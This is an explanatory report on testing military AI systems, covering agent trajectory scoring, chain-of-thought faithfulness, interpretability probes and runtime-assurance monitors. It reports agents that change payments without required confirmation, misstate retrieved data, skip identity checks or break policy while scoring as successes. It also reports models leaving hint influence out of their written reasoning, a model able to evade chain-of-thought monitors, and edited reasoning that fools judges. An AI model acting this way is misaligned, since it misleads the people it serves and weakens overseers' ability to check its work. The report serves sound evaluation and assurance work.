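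The definition of a behavioural test leaves the hardest part to the tester, who must find a B that differs whenever φ does. For the matched networks read after two steps, no such B exists. For a detector with a shortcut that nobody suspects, such a B may exist, but testers don't know what to measure. Cherep and colleagues regard inspecting a model's internals as complementary to behavioural tests, because the tests can find a pattern and inspection can then explain what produces it. They also point out that findings about internal components are hard to turn into general statements about what a system will do in a new environment.

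## Agents that act in many steps: when the right result hides a wrong route

An AI agent is in one respect easier to examine than an image classifier, because it leaves a record of the steps it took to reach its result. Testers can read this record without inspecting the model's internals, but many benchmarks score only the final outcome.

### From one output to a chain of actions

A classifier receives a picture and returns a label, but an agent can take many steps to complete a task. If a staff officer asks an agent what has changed at an enemy port since yesterday, the agent may search a satellite archive, run a program that counts ships, look up a note it stored last week, pass a radio intercept to a second agent for translation, and then write its answer. The officer doesn't specify any of these steps. The full sequence, including every tool call and intermediate result, is called the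 agent's trajectory.

Richard and colleagues distinguish three levels at which such a system is hard to test. The first is the model, which interprets text and selects the next action. The second is the agent, which is the model plus the software that supplies memory, tools and a loop that keeps calling the model until the task is finished. The third is the deployed system, which also includes other agents, the human operators and their organisation.

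Agent Network, the Pentagon's new set of tools for commanders, is meant to work at the third level. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a June 2026 announcement by the Department of War, says that the department's AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The project builds on work by the contractors Palantir and Lumbra. The agents are supposed to produce options "within seconds". According to the announcement, they do not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders make every decision. But a commander chooses among options that agents prepared from sources they searched, so an error in those earlier steps can still affect the decision.

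The announcement promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development and fielding, but does not describe the tests. Many other defence offices are starting to use agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a defence intelligence security official from outside the programme, who said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

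### How errors accumulate

If an agent must get all 50 steps of a task right, and has an independent 99 percent chance at each, it completes the task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Small differences in the reliability of each step therefore greatly affect the chance of completing a long task.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
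| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

An agent would need to be right about 99.8 percent of the time at each step to finish a 50-step task nine times in ten.

In practice, an agent's steps depend on each other. As Richard and colleagues explain, each step's output becomes part of the next step's input, so an early variation carries forward and can change both the route and the result. Multiplying the steps' success rates still gives the right answer if each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Testers seldom have those figures, and may have tested each step separately on tidy inputs they wrote themselves. If the agent's success rate per step drops from 99 to 98 percent when it works from its own earlier notes, its chance of completing 50 steps falls from 61 to 36 percent.

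The simple calculation can also be too pessimistic. Suppose an agent starts 2 percent of its missions with the wrong map reference and gets half the steps in those missions wrong, but makes no errors in the rest. It gets 1 percent of all steps wrong, yet completes 98 percent of missions without an error. Agents can also notice mistakes and repair them. If an agent with a 99 percent success rate per step repairs four out of five errors before they do harm, its effective success rate rises to 99.8 percent, and it completes about 90 percent of 50-step tasks.

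Because errors cluster, testers should count whole missions rather than steps when they estimate reliability from a run of passes. If they draw a new scenario for each mission and reset the agent's memory, the missions can be independent even though the steps within them are not.

### What established testing takes for granted

In a study from August 2026, Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence current test methods can justify when armed forces use agents in command and control, which covers planning, directing and coordinating forces. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if a document made clear what testers examine, when they do so and what criterion they use. They then worked out what each practice presupposes about the system under test. They also interviewed about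 a dozen specialists found through personal contacts.

They identified eight assumptions in four groups. Specifiability means testers can describe the system well enough in advance to design tests. Stability means the description remains true. Composability means testing the parts provides some evidence about the whole, and supervisability means a human operator can keep control.

| Group | What established methods assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
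|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents put together new actions as they run |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to search, and may treat text they find there as instructions |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed before fielding | New tools and subagents can join later |
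| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Variation builds up from step to step, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents break the objective into smaller goals and reorder them |
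| Composability | A component behaves in the assembly much as it did in its own tests | Each agent receives text that another agent wrote during the mission, not the inputs its testers used |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | Opacity, changing behaviour and delegation leave operators with a poorer understanding and less time |

Richard and colleagues inferred these effects from the literature and the properties of agents. They did not try any of the 240 practices on an agent, and most of the documents they read predate the use of agents. Classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

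The inference is also stronger for some assumptions than for others. The case that trials are not independent is among the weaker ones, because variation between the steps of a mission does not make separate missions depend on one another. Only something that carries over from one mission to the next, such as memory, does that. Buyers can also restore several assumptions by switching off memory or forbidding new tools, but they then lose some of what they wanted the agent for.

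### Three scenarios from the study

The study illustrates the assumptions with invented scenarios. In one, a system that recommends which military units should do which tasks proposes two changes. The first moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second removes the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the class "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one. The tester can list the units and data feeds, but not every reassignment the system might build from them.

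Another system helps staff officers plan a campaign over an extended period. It keeps a history of earlier options and assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to separate subagents. Two staffs give it the same problem and receive different plans after different lengths of time, though neither staff has made a mistake. Evaluators can judge each plan, but to judge the system they need to know how widely its plans vary and how bad the worst ones are. Some variation is harmless, since two human staffs would probably not write identical plans either.

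The same planning system can also produce a plan whose parts do not fit together. For example, the supply subagent may schedule fuel for the fourth day while the strike subagent bases its plan on the aircraft leaving on the second. Each part would pass its own tests, because the fault exists only in the combined plan. Richard and colleagues point out that staff officers used to check each other's work as they coordinated, and that this check disappears when software does the coordinating.

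In a third scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of ships, using radar, aircraft, sonar and allied reports. When the watch changes, the agent passes on its inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which. If radar detects a small, slow vessel and the agent infers that it is a fishing boat, the relieving officer sees it listed as a fishing boat and can't tell whether anyone saw one. The stored inference may also affect the agent's later behaviour, such as which contacts it asks the sensors to check again.

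Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test, and the configuration records still describe the system that testers approved. Freezing the memory would keep the system as it was when tested, but then the agent could not carry the picture from one watch to the next, which is what the navy wanted it to do.

### Scoring the result and scoring the route

Outcome scoring checks whether a task ended with the expected result, for example whether a database contains the right entries. Trajectory scoring also examines the steps the agent took. *GroundEval* (2026) gives each run one score for its answer and another for whether the agent followed a valid path to the evidence. It then multiplies the combined score by (1 − v)², where v is the rate at which the agent's tool calls broke the rules. A run keeps 81 percent of its score at a violation rate of 10 percent and 25 percent at a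 rate of 50 percent, so correct answers cannot make up for many violations.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often the two kinds of scoring disagree on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer under written policies. In one airline task, a passenger wanted to move a trip to the next day at the cheapest economy fare and asked for the refund on a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate. The agent then switched to a gift card without asking the passenger for the explicit confirmation that the policy required. It had also told the passenger that the second flight left at 5 p.m., although the record it had retrieved gave 11 p.m. The benchmark awarded full marks because the database ended up with the right flights and the expected payment method.

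The researchers ran three models four times on each task. A language model then read the transcripts and checked six things. Two concerned the customer: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every question. The other four concerned the agent's conduct: whether it obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it said it had done and reported retrieved data accurately. Each check I is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and U is the benchmark's own verdict. The stricter score is

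U′ = U · I₁ · I₂ · I₃ · I₄ · I₅ · I₆,

so a single violation turns a success into a failure.

| Model | Retail, outcome only | Retail, with the six checks | Airline, outcome only | Airline, with the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 percent of the recorded successes contained at least one violation, depending on the model and the domain. The checks also changed the ranking of the models: Mistral beat Kimi on retail tasks when only the outcome counted, but fell behind once the checks applied. Judged by outcome alone, GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58 percent of retail tasks. With the checks, that figure fell to 24 percent.

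GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, so the researchers read all 131 airline successes it had flagged. They confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of the flags for each model. Few of the flags were therefore false alarms, but this check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The strict score also treats every violation alike, so an agent that misquotes a baggage rule loses as much as one that changes a payment without permission.

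The rate depends heavily on what researchers count as a violation. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, extracted rules from the agents' instructions and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke at least one rule in 48 of the 58 runs with a perfect outcome score. Many of these violations were minor. The most common, with 449 of the 723 instances recorded for that model, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Another model, o4-mini, never broke that rule, but seven times it went ahead with changes to an account without checking the customer's identity. A single violation rate would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet look worse, although most buyers would worry more about o4-mini.

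*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for more specific faults, such as ignoring an error message or writing data while an important ambiguity was unresolved. It found them in 9.3 percent of the runs that passed the outcome check (2,904 of 31,135). The tasks must have been fairly easy for these agents, because fewer than 1 percent of all runs failed the check. The 9.3 percent figure is approximate, because the labels differed from human reviewers' judgments on 20 of the 300 runs the reviewers examined.

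Some unusual routes merely waste time. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) studies agents that operate software through a screen. In 51 percent of 1,294 successful runs, the agent strayed from the expected path or repeated actions without making progress. An agent that does this may be fast enough for office work but too slow for air defence.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much testers miss when they do not use the trajectory. On its 300 tasks, an ordinary language-model judge missed 44 percent of the safety violations and 13 percent of the robustness failures (failures to cope when something goes wrong) that a fuller grading process found with evidence from the trajectories. The fuller process may have missed some too, so the true shares could be higher. None of these experiments used a military system, and their percentages cannot be carried over to one. But they show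 that outcome scores can hide violations that matter, so a buyer should decide which violations would make a result unacceptable and have testers count those.

Trajectory scoring can also penalise good work. *DynSTEER* (2026) notes that most existing methods compare an agent's steps with a single reference path, although many tasks have several valid solutions. Testers can avoid some of this problem by setting rules that the steps must follow. For example, they might require an agent to confirm a target's position with two sources before it proposes a strike, but let it choose which two.

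Outcome scoring has a similar weakness when its designers have thought of only one good ending. In another of Cao and colleagues' cases, an airline customer could not cancel or change a ticket, so the agent offered a new booking that the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulation stopped before the agent could make the booking. The agent received full marks because the database was unchanged, and would have scored zero if it had completed the booking.

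### Narrower claims that testers might support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims, each of which could form part of an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims to evidence. These claims cover the first three groups of assumptions. The researchers left out supervisability because testing it requires experiments with human operators, and because nobody can judge whether operators rely on a system appropriately without first knowing how it normally behaves.

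| Claim | What testers would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and context | A declared set of operating conditions, with scenarios sampled from it | Military conditions are hard to specify, and an enemy can change them |
| Testers can recognise an invalid plan even when the final answer looks right | Checks on individual steps, their order and the tools used | Reviewing long logs is expensive, and open-ended plans have no single correct answer |
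| Software checks high-consequence actions before they take effect | Rules precise enough for a program to apply | A mission goal in plain language is vaguer than such a rule |
| Testers can tell changed behaviour from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting state, then monitoring in service | A baseline that updates itself may absorb slow changes |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and experiments on stored memories | Developers seldom record where each memory came from |
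| A correction reaches everything that depends on the wrong information | Records of which conclusions came from which data | Agents may act on old copies first |
| Results for single agents hold for the group, or testers can measure and explain the difference | Repeated scenarios with the agents connected in different ways | The differences may be smaller than normal variation |
| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages and structured handovers | The messages are often free text with no specification |
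| Testers can trace a failure to its source and see how errors spread | Known faults inserted at handovers | A well-formed message can still be wrong |
| Testers can detect behaviour that arises only in the group | Monitoring during integration and in service | Nobody has validated the thresholds for raising an alarm |

Testers would first measure how much the planning system's behaviour normally varies. They would fix the model, the tools and the starting memory, run each of several problems many times, and record how much the plans and planning times differ for each problem. They could then set an acceptable range and check later behaviour against it.

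Claims about groups of agents depend on measuring the variation between runs. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than that variation. Tests of single models can also be misleading about a group. In an experiment they describe, an attacker who used two models together obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. This is a good reason to attack the assembled system as well as its parts, although the experiment did not involve a command system.

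For the system that passes information between watches, developers could label every stored item with its source and time, so that officers can tell an observation from an inference. The navy could also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, periodically run both versions on the same sample of live inputs, and investigate when their outputs diverge. Testers can gather this evidence only after the system enters service, so Richard and colleagues want the decision to field an agent to remain open, with set conditions under which evidence expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

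Many of the methods behind the ten claims are described only in preprints, and researchers have not validated them in command and control. The claim about normal variation is probably the closest to practical use, since testers mainly need a fixed starting state and enough runs. The claims about corrections and emergent behaviour are much further from it.

### What a log leaves out

A log records which sources an agent searched and which tools it called, but not why. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a coordination system reorders priorities during a campaign. It may be responding to new intelligence, as intended, or it may have misinterpreted what the commander wanted. Either cause can produce the same new order of priorities.

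Cao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which cannot detect faulty reasoning that happens to produce correct outputs. They suggest logging the reasoning that many models write out before they act. That would provide more evidence, but the written reasoning is itself an output of the model and may not match what the model does next. In the case of the 11 p.m. flight, the agent's written reasoning converted the time correctly, but its message to the passenger still said 5 p.m.

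An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a model-based judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing that reasoning, while leaving the agent's actions the same, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. Judges' verdicts also changed when researchers reworded the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using such judges to explore logs and decide which to examine first, and validating the judges before relying on their verdicts.

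Testers can learn more about what caused an agent's behaviour by replaying a recorded mission with the same tool responses and changing one stored memory. If they delete the inference about the fishing boat and the agent now requests another radar check, and this result holds over repeated runs, they have good evidence that the inference influenced its behaviour. Replay is limited because the changed agent may request data that the software never recorded. Even a successful replay shows only that a memory affected the decision. To learn how the model used that memory, testers have to examine the model's internal computation.

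## Looking inside: instruments, explanations and interpretability

To learn how a system turned its inputs into a decision, testers need white-box tests, which read or change the system's internal state. The coarsest record what one part of the system passes to the next, and the finest change single values inside a neural network. Many language models also write out their reasoning, which testers can read without special instruments.

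### Recording each stage

Military writers often describe a decision as a loop of four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. The Department of Defense applies this loop to autonomous systems. Sensors turn signals into data. Software then identifies objects in the data and combines them with stored information to build a world model, the system's picture of its surroundings. Planning software chooses an action, and the system carries it out. The Department wants testers to examine every stage, because noise or delay in one can grow into a serious problem in a later one.

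Cognitive instrumentation is software built into an AI system to record its operation as it happens, including the sensor readings, the internal picture of the environment and the path to the decision. Testers can use the records to tell a coding error from a poor algorithm, a lack of training data or a faulty sensor. The instrumentation requires a modular design, in which separate components exchange data through defined interfaces where recorders can be attached. American law already requires modular designs, and the Department also recommends testing components one at a time to make faults easier to isolate.

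Suppose a drone mistakes a civilian fuel lorry for a missile launcher and recommends attacking it. An end-to-end test would record one failure. The instruments might record this:

| Stage | Recorded | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A sharp picture of the lorry | Correct |
| Detector | 60% lorry, 40% launcher | Unsure, but favours the right answer |
| World model | 80% launcher | Wrong |
| Decision | Recommends an attack, because 80% is above the limit of 75% | Correct, given the 80% |

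The world model had combined the detector's output with a report of launchers on that road. In the model, such a report was six times more likely if the vehicle was a launcher than if it was a lorry. This raised the odds of a launcher from 40:60 to 240:60, a probability of 80 percent. But the report was a week old, and the software should have discarded it.

Testers can check this diagnosis by rerunning the recorded mission from the middle. Porter and colleagues recommend stepping backward through the stages while varying the recorded data. The testers first give the decision stage the label "lorry". It recommends nothing, so that stage works when its input is right. Then they restore the detector's output and delete the old report. The world model stays at 40 percent, and the decision stage again recommends nothing.

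Porter and colleagues want this kind of evidence because even a sound decision rule sometimes fails. Developers who can't tell an unlucky case from a bad rule may add training data, which might not fix the fault and could disrupt previously good behaviour. The system has to record this evidence itself, because a person's description of a scene groups together situations that the software treats as different.

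Recording the stages works less well when the fault lies in how two components fit together. Suppose the report in the example was current, but the detector was overconfident, so that only 20 percent of the vehicles it scored at 40 percent were really launchers. Multiplying the correct odds of 20 to 80 by six gives a probability of 60 percent, so the drone should not have recommended an attack. The detector would still pass a test that counted correct labels, and the world model would pass a test that supplied accurate percentages. The Department warns that modular designs can conceal such dependencies, which it calls hidden coupling, and that the resulting failures are hard to diagnose.

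The recorders also don't capture what happens inside the neural network. If the detector had reported 93 percent for "launcher", the record would show that the fault was in the detector, but not why it occurred. Porter and colleagues write that it is unclear what to record in such a network beyond the first inputs and the final output, because nobody knows which units matter. The Department says that instrumentation may not make AI components understandable, and that testers may need separate explanation tools.

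Cognitive instrumentation is still undeveloped. The guidebook says that "resources are lacking" for it and refers readers to a 2019 paper on explainable AI. It also warns of the cost and the volume of data. Testers can have trouble getting access even to a well-designed system. Porter and colleagues report that contractors' proprietary claims had already made several otherwise transparent systems black boxes to their testers, and they advise the government to buy rights to the decision software and its data.

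### What a system writes about its own reasoning

Researchers call a language model's written reasoning its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. However, the text is useful as evidence of how the model reached its answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer.

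Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions and six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7 percent of the time in the least faithful model and 89.9 percent in the most faithful. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency.

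These rates depend partly on the scoring method. Young cites a comparison in which three automatic methods scored the same 10,276 cases and produced overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that appealed to the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A buyer should therefore be wary of a single faithfulness figure, though the differences between models are too large to be due to scoring alone.

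What testers can detect also depends on whether they see a model's private reasoning or only its visible answer. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two kinds of text in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, and found that they diverged in 55.4 percent. The rate ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent across models. An officer who sees only the final answer may miss an influence that is recorded in the private reasoning.

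In these experiments the hint was part of the question, but an agent in a headquarters would get much of its information from databases, messages and stored notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters where the hint appears. They asked 15 models for views on disputed matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of what the user would prefer to hear. The same wording appeared in either the user's message or a tool result. The evidence was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

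The researchers counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. They then measured how often the answer followed the user's preference (F) and how often, among those answers, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer (V). The rate of unrecorded influence is

U = F × (1 − V).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60 percent of those, then U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent.

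All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The rate of unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded less about cues in the user's message, which was not an improvement. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

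Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers in the transcripts. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen tailored answer above an untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1. Given both the reasoning and the answer, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. When the cue had come through a tool, seeing the reasoning made no detectable difference to its score. With a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, seeing the reasoning improved the score slightly in every condition.

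The researchers wrote each tool call into the transcript beforehand, so the models did not choose them, and the questions were political and ethical, not military. An automated judge decided what counted as recording a decision. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main pattern. That pattern is worrying for a staff agent, because an agent with a stored note that the commander favours air strikes may rank the options accordingly without writing down that it did so.

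Even reasoning that mentions the right factor may not have produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how much each written step affected the final answer. In one small model, a planted cue raised agreement with the suggested answer from 37 to 95 percent. With the cue present, most of the written steps had no appreciable effect, because the cue had largely determined the answer before the reasoning began. Written steps seem to matter more without a cue. Models were then committed to their wrong answers from the start in only 1 to 3 percent of cases, or 12.4 percent for a model trained to reason at length.

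This source of evidence may also be getting weaker. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the document published with GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI adds that models of this class could evade its monitors, mostly in trials that instructed them to try. It also found that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore behave better while giving testers less evidence of why. A programme that relies on reading a model's reasoning would have to measure how faithful that reasoning is again for each new model.

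### Reading internal states with a probe

An image detector does not produce written reasoning, so testers have to work with the numbers inside it. A probe is a small formula used to estimate one property from those numbers.

Suppose testers suspect that a stop-sign detector responds to red. They collect 2,000 pictures, half of them with a red object, and make sure that signs are equally common in both halves. They run every picture through the detector and save the values of 500 units in one layer, h₁ to h₅₀₀. Using 1,000 of the pictures, they fit the formula

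s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₀₀h₅₀₀ + b,

choosing the weights w and the constant b so that s is positive when there is a red object and negative when there is none. Then they try the formula on the other 1,000 pictures. If it is right 95 percent of the time, that layer contains information about red.

This doesn't show that the detector uses the information, because the colour may be a by-product that has no effect on the detector's output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to compile a rich catalogue of information present in networks. They caution that researchers still need to consider what they may conclude from the presence of information. The probe may also be working out the colour itself. The original picture contains the colour too, so a sufficiently elaborate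 probe could find red before the network had processed anything. Testers should therefore keep probes simple and try them on the raw pictures for comparison.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that the probe's formula can't detect. For example, no weighted sum of two on-off units can identify the cases where exactly one is on.

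A probe is enough for some uses. Srivastava's proposal, for example, only needs the probe to flag that a hidden condition is present, provided testers know how accurate the probe is. But to find out whether the detector stops because of red, testers have to change something and see whether it still stops.

### Changing internal states

An intervention changes a value inside a running network, as He and colleagues did when they copied values from one run into another. A tiny network illustrates what interventions add. It has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and its output should be on only when exactly one input is 1, a function called exclusive or (XOR).

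| Inputs on | Unit 1 (A + B) | Unit 2 (A + B − 1, but never below 0) | Output (unit 1 − 2 × unit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 (off) |
| Exactly one | 1 | 0 | 1 (on) |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 (off) |

One explanation is that unit 1 detects whether at least one input is on, unit 2 detects whether both are, and the network switches on for "at least one, but not both". Another is that the output depends only on whether unit 1's value is 1, which happens exactly when one input is on, and that unit 2 is left over from training and does nothing. Both explanations fit every input and every recorded value, so we can't tell which is right by recording more values.

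Testers can decide between the two explanations by swapping one value. They run the network with only A on, which gives 1 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2. Before the network computes its output, they replace unit 2's 0 with 1, its value when both inputs are on. The output becomes 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which counts as off. If unit 2 did nothing, the output would have stayed on, so the second explanation is wrong. The first explanation correctly predicts the result of this swap and every other swap of this kind.

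Testers could give the stop-sign detector two pictures that differ only in whether a parked van is red or blue. While the detector processed the blue picture, they would replace the internal values that carry the colour with those from the red picture, and watch the score for "stop". If the score jumped from 0.05 to 0.90, they would have strong evidence that red causes the detector to report a stop sign.

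If the score did not move, testers could conclude less, because other units might carry the same information by a second route. Swaps can also put a network into a state that no input produces. In the small network, for example, no input sets units 1 and 2 both to 1. Someone who only wants to know what the intact network does with real inputs could therefore use the wrong explanation and never get a wrong answer. In a large network, an unnatural state could also trigger behaviour that would never occur in service. Testers can reduce that risk by swapping values between similar pictures.

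As with Kaur's teams of attackers, testers need to know how often inspectors find the faults that exist. They could measure this with a blind audit. Developers would train some networks with a planted fault, such as a reliance on red, and others without one, then give them to inspectors without saying which were which. Suppose the inspectors found the fault in eight of ten faulty networks and raised a false alarm on one sound network in ten. A clean report would then multiply the odds of a fault by 0.2 / 0.9, making them 4.5 times lower. Suppose a second team, which could see only inputs and outputs, found the fault in three of the ten faulty networks, with the same rate of false alarms. Its clean report would multiply the odds by 0.7 / 0.9, making them only about 22% lower. Comparing the two results would measure how much internal access helps, at least for faults like the planted ones.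 Faults that arise by accident could be harder to find.

### When several explanations fit

The swap in the small network ruled out one of the two explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of evidence always leave only one explanation. They trained very small networks on simple logical tasks so that they could list and check every candidate explanation. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, computes XOR perfectly.

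The researchers tried the two common interpretability strategies. One is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then work out what its units mean. In the XOR network, many circuits reproduced the behaviour without error. For each of these circuits, the researchers also found several ways to read the units as logic gates, all consistent with the recorded values.

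In the other strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that behave like its intermediate steps. To check the match, they change a step in the algorithm and the corresponding units in the network, then compare the outputs. The score is the share of these interventions for which the outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR, and each got a perfect score of 1 in several different places in the network. So two rival explanations can both pass every intervention of the kind that refuted the idle unit 2.

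This objection is serious for weapons testing. An inspector might report that a detector recognises signs by their shape and support this with a perfect score, when another inspector could have reported a different mechanism, also with a perfect score.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that explanations need not be unique, as long as they predict what the network will do or let people control it. Engineers who find that switching off certain units stops a detector from responding to red have learned something useful, whichever account of those units is right. Researchers who think real understanding requires a single explanation could adopt stricter standards. Others would require an explanation to pass several complementary tests instead of one.

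Philosophers of science also point out that different explanations of the same thing can all be true if they describe it at different levels of detail. A chemist and a cook, for example, may both correctly explain why bread rises. This only partly answers the problem here, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations that had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way.

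The size of the networks is a better reason for caution. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is very little behaviour to test an explanation against. A detector that handles millions of different pictures gives investigators many more chances to refute a wrong explanation. But it also has far more units, which leaves more room for rival explanations that fit. Méloux and colleagues could list every rival in their networks, which nobody can do for a detector. The study therefore proves that a perfect score does not guarantee a unique explanation, but it does not establish how often rivals exist in a working system.

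For testers, the most practical reply is probably to require explanations to make useful predictions. If two explanations of a detector predict different outputs for a red van, testers can show it a red van and see which prediction is right. The remaining danger is a rival explanation nobody has thought of, because testers can't know where its predictions would differ.

### What inspection can support today

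By the middle of 2024, researchers could extract readable features from models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to rewrite a layer's values as a short list of active features. Barez and colleagues list instability as one of this method's failure modes, since the features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random seed. An inspector who finds a feature for "red vehicle" should therefore check that it reappears in a second training run.

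The survey discusses three uses of interpretability for safety: editing what a model knows, steering it by altering its internal values, and monitoring those values while it works. But it says it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly, such as deceptive behaviour, which standard safety measures do not reliably withstand. It also lists risks of relying on interpretability, including false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding, failure once a system is in use, and exploitation by attackers. It treats interpretability as one method among many and discusses how to combine it with behavioural evaluation.

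Inspection before a weapon is accepted is still useful, though mostly for finding faults rather than ruling them out. If a probe or an intervention suggests that a detector relies on red, testers can confirm it in an afternoon with a few painted vehicles, and the developers can retrain the network. Finding no sign of such reliance is much weaker evidence, because the probe may have missed it, other units may be responsible for it, or another explanation may fit the same results.

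## Restricting what the system can do: monitors and mathematical proof

Inspection rarely rules out a fault, so engineers also try to make a learned system safe without knowing how it reaches its outputs. They can add a simpler program that stops the system from crossing set limits, or they can prove mathematically that every input in a certain range leads to an acceptable output. Both methods can cover situations that nobody has tested, but only if someone can state the limit in quantities a computer can measure.

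### A monitor that takes over in time

Fighter pilots already fly with monitors of this kind. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in F-16s. Hard manoeuvres can make pilots black out or lose their bearings, so an automatic system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. When it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, without having to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or careless.

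Runtime assurance applies the same idea to a learned controller. Many times a second, the controller proposes a command, and a monitor, which is an ordinary program, reads the aircraft's altitude, speed and position. The monitor calculates whether a simple backup controller could still keep the aircraft within its limits if it took over now. If it could, a switching rule lets the learned controller's command through. If not, the rule hands control to the backup, which flies a manoeuvre that engineers have already verified, such as levelling off.

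Suppose an aircraft must stay above a certain altitude and is sinking at v = 100 metres per second. Once the monitor acts, the aircraft takes d = 0.5 seconds to respond and then accelerates upward at a = 40 metres per second squared. The height it loses is

v × d + v² / (2a) = 100 × 0.5 + 100² / (2 × 40) = 50 + 125 = 175 metres.

The monitor must therefore act at least 175 metres above the floor. At a sink rate of 200 metres per second, the same formula gives 600 metres. A fixed warning altitude would be too low for a steep dive or needlessly high for a shallow one.

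The calculation does not require knowing how the learned controller works, but it assumes that the sink rate stays constant during the delay. If the controller's last command accelerates the aircraft downwards at 20 metres per second squared, the aircraft will be sinking at 110 metres per second when the pull-up starts, and will need about 204 metres in total. Engineers therefore have to allow for the worst command that the aircraft can carry out. They also have to know how hard the aircraft can pull up. If damage limits it to 30 metres per second squared, a monitor that acts 175 metres above the floor will let the aircraft sink about 42 metres below it.

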